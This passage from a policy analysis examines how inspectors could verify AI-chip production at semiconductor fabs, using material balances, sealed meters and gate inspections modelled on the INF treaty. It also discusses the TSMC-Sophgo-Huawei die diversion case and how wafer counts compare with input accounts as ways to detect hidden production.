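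Sealed meters at the machines would help inspectors detect diversions that leave the residual at zero, because they split the residual into stock drawn minus meter readings (S − M) and meter readings minus expected use (M − E). Suppose a fab declares that it drew 124,000 litres from stock, exactly what its declared wafers needed, but also uses 3,000 litres from a hidden supply. The meters total 127,000 litres, so S − M is −3,000 and M − E is +3,000, although the two still sum to a residual of zero.

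A large negative S − M means the machines used more than the stock supplied. If the meters are accurate to 0.5 percent, 3,000 litres is more than four times the likely error. Inspectors should therefore test each half separately, as well as their sum. They would still be unlikely to notice a hidden supply of 0.6 percent, which is about the size of the meter error.

An operator could avoid the meters by running the hidden wafers through machines that aren't on the declared list. Design verification would be the main defence, because inspectors could walk along the pipes and compare every connection with the drawings. Cameras at the loading docks would show deliveries that don't appear in the stores account. Unannounced visits work better here than they do against changes of recipe, because an operator can't remove a machine or a pipe in two hours and hidden wafers stay on the floor for a long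 time. If a fab makes one hidden batch a year and it takes three months, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one of four random visits falls within those months, and a 97 percent chance with twelve visits. The inspectors would still have to find the wafers once inside.

### Records that all agree

A state that controls the fab may also control its suppliers, the customs service and the packaging plant. It could give inspectors a complete set of figures for a smaller fab than the real one. Every shipment would match a receipt, and the residual would look normal, with some invented scatter so that the balance wasn't suspiciously perfect. Inspectors can catch this only with evidence that the state didn't produce.

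Inspectors' own meters and cameras could provide some of these checks. For example, a camera over a coating machine could count the wafers going in, which would test the log that inspectors use to calculate expected consumption. But the state owns the building and could run a pipe around a meter or move the hidden work out of the camera's view. Seals show whether someone has opened an instrument, but not whether all the material passes through it. Inspectors would therefore have to repeat the design check from time to time, particularly after construction work.

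Staff interviews might reveal diversions that instruments miss. Three hundred hidden wafers a month would fill only 12 of the about 2,000 boxes entering production, and automated vehicles would carry them, so few people on the factory floor would need to know. But others would have to order the masks, arrange the packaging and explain the missing wafers to engineers who study yield. Inspectors could ask several of them about the same week's production and compare their answers.

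Employees interviewed by inspectors might fear punishment for speaking honestly, and the state could choose who was available. Under the arms-control rules discussed below, inspectors put their questions through escorts from the inspected side. Inspectors would learn little about a cheating state from such interviews, so a fab treaty would have to allow private ones.

A fab can also move production out of a monitored category without falsifying any quantities. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese memory maker CXMT escaped US export controls on advanced memory after the 2023 rules changed how to calculate the size of a chip's features. CXMT renamed its process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19 without changing the process itself. If a treaty relied on such labels, consumption ratios would be useful, because a renamed process would still use the same amount of each material per wafer.

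### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Material accounts can be accurate and still fail to stop chips from reaching a prohibited buyer. In October 2024, reports emerged that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC die inside. US export controls prohibit TSMC from making chips for Huawei. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die reportedly matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from TSMC. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments.

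Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated that nearly 3 million chips matched the Sophgo design and likely ended up with Huawei (Reuters, *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, in the South China Morning Post). SemiAnalysis says Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies and held them as a "die bank". Sources told Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million, which he said would be enough for a million of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processors (WorldECR, 2025). By SemiAnalysis' count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors of all kinds in 2024.

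If each die is 665 mm², about four-fifths the size of an H100's, a wafer holds about 80. Two to three million dies would then take 25,000 to 37,500 wafers, or more if some dies were defective. SemiAnalysis' first report on the case, in October 2024, mentioned only "thousands" of wafers. The possible fine supports a larger number, because US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions. A fine of $1 billion therefore implies sales of at least $500 million. Over 5,000 wafers, that would be $100,000 each, several times what fabs are thought to charge.

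Inspectors would almost certainly have noticed if the example fab had hidden that many wafers in one year, since the smallest diversion they could reliably detect is 9,700 wafers. But there is no sign that TSMC hid any. It made the wafers for a paying customer, so the blanks, resist and gases would have matched the declared output. A register of masks would also have shown a legitimate order. Inspectors would have had to ask why an affiliate of Bitmain, a supplier of bitcoin-mining equipment, wanted so many large dies, and where it was sending them.

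Sophgo denied ever having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, according to The Edge Malaysia. In January 2025 the US government put several Sophgo companies on its trade blacklist, citing the risk of diversion to Huawei (Federal Register, 2025).

The government's other responses mostly concern customers. The same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that required more reporting on newer customers and gave approved packaging companies a role in checking the number of transistors on a finished chip. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It leaves fabs and packagers fewer ways to clear chips from designers that the US hasn't approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Fabs and packagers must presume that a logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or newer process falls under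 the controls if it meets certain transistor-count criteria, unless an approved designer vouches for it. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had put several shipments on hold for review, but TSMC hadn't confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

These checks could stop another case like Sophgo's at the order stage, which material accounting cannot do. But they depend on the fab wanting to comply, and a state-owned fab might be making the undeclared chips for the state itself.

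### Gate inspections at missile plants

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) is a precedent for monitoring a factory's output without accounting for its inputs. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep assembling the SS-25 at a plant in Votkinsk. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main differences were that the SS-25 had three stages rather than two and a second stage 3.07 metres long rather than 2.87. American inspectors had to detect that 20-centimetre difference through a closed canister.

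From July 1988 each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Soviet inspectors went to a rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. Each side's inspectors could patrol the fence but not enter the plant.

The treaty's inspection protocol, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, required every load big and heavy enough to be a banned missile to pass through one gate. The plant had to declare each such load before it arrived there, and inspectors could weigh and measure it. If the plant declared a permitted missile, they could also image the canister's contents. They could let smaller vehicles go without further inspection. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and measure the missile inside. Assuming a plant shipped 100 canisters a year and ten held banned missiles, eight random openings would have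 a 58 percent chance of finding at least one. The protocol also prohibited aircraft from landing inside the fence except in an emergency.

The imaging system, an X-ray machine called CargoScan, wasn't working until the end of March 1990, almost 21 months after inspections began. Soviet officials had objected to the storage of the magnetic tapes and the X-ray safety procedures, among other things. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out before the two sides had agreed that the machine was ready, and the inspectors kept it under watch in their compound. Eight days later the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request, then removed the railcar without a scan. They also sent out two more railcars that the inspectors could only measure by hand. The US secretary of state protested, and five days of talks at the plant settled the dispute. The inspectors' other rights were useful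 while it lasted, and a fab treaty should also not rely on a single instrument.

The gate inspections at Votkinsk and Magna ended in May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). By then a later treaty on strategic arms had its own gate inspections.

The table compares gate inspections with the input accounts described earlier.

| | INF gate inspections | Input accounts at a fab |
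|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors work | Outside the fence | In the stores, along the pipes and at the machines |
| What they learn | Size, weight and outline of large loads | Layers per product, materials per layer, rework and stock |
| Effect on the plant | One exit for large loads, with stops for measurement | Meters on machines, witnessed runs and monthly records |
| What they can miss | Anything that stays inside | Anything that false ratios or undeclared supplies cover |

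Companies would find gates much less threatening to their secrets, but gates still burden a working plant. At Magna, the US government and the Hercules Corporation, which ran the plant, built a two-mile fence around 185 acres, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through each week.

At a fab, however, inspectors would have to search vans and probably employees' bags. A missile stage needs a large truck or a railcar, while 300 hidden wafers weigh about 38 kg and fit in 12 boxes. If two inspectors spent half an hour on each of 450 vehicles a week, the searches would take 450 inspector-hours, which a team of 30 could manage. Inspectors would also need to open the declared boxes and check the wafers against the mask register, since a box of AI chips looks the same as a box of phone chips.

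Unlike monthly balances, gates would let inspectors stop a wafer on its way out, when it still needs at least ten weeks of packaging and assembly. Inspectors could also check incoming deliveries, which the INF inspectors had no need to do. This would be a good way to find supplies that were never entered in the accounts, but only if the fence enclosed every connected building.

Limits on numbers are harder to enforce than bans. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the planned strategic arms treaty would probably require inspectors to tag legal weapons as they left production, so that any weapon without a tag would be evidence of secret production. Similarly, with a chip register, any unregistered chip would be evidence of secret production.

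### Whether input accounts are needed

Most proposals to track AI chips leave materials out, and there is a good case for doing so.

Counting wafers is more precise than measuring input materials. In the example fab, a count could reveal a diversion of 2,000 wafers a year, compared with 9,700 for a combined balance of four inputs. Its main weakness is that it misses wafers made from undeclared blanks, but those still have to go through a lithography machine, where inspectors could count them with their own sealed counters. At 12 EUV layers per wafer, the fab would need 600,000 EUV passes a month. If each machine handles 120 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, eight or nine machines would be enough, and putting counters on those would be far easier than metering 200 resist pumps. A counter that also read the identity of each mask would reveal an unregistered mask the first time the fab used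 it.

Input accounts also cost more in secrecy and false alarms, and they still wouldn't catch a fab that reported good dies as bad.

Input accounts would help because a fab's counts could be false. Wafer records, scrap records and exposure logs all come from the fab's own systems, so an operator who controlled the software could change them together. But suppliers' invoices are in other companies' files, often in other countries. Ilhan and colleagues argue that no single technique protects well enough against tampering in chipmaking, and recommend layers of checks.

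Input accounts help more when the diversion is larger. Suppose counts catch every hidden wafer unless the operator falsifies them, and the operator has a 10 percent chance of doing so successfully. With counts alone, inspectors would miss 10 percent of cheating fabs. Adding input accounts would reduce that share to 6.6 percent for a diversion of 3,600 wafers and to 0.5 percent for 9,700. Input accounts are therefore most useful for limiting how much a fab could make while its counts were false.

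They would also be useful after an interruption. If a state shut inspectors out for three months, or a camera failed, nobody could go back and count the wafers, but the inspectors could still compare opening and closing stocks with suppliers' deliveries. If they had to accept the operator's figures for losses, with the 1.7 percent error estimated earlier for resist, they could detect hidden production of about 8,400 wafers or more in a quarter when the factory declared 150,000.

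These checks depend on who controls the suppliers. When a fab buys its resist from Japan, the sale leaves a record that the fab's own government can't easily alter. But a state with its own resist, gas and wafer industries could falsify the input records along with the counts. Other governments would especially want to check a state that had built those industries to get around export controls.

A cheaper version would use only suppliers' deliveries and a single average ratio for the whole fab. It would keep most recipes secret, but its error of around 5 percent would hide diversions much smaller than 99,000 wafers a year. Treaty negotiators would probably start with counts and sealed lithography counters, then add detailed input accounts, first at large fabs that import their materials.
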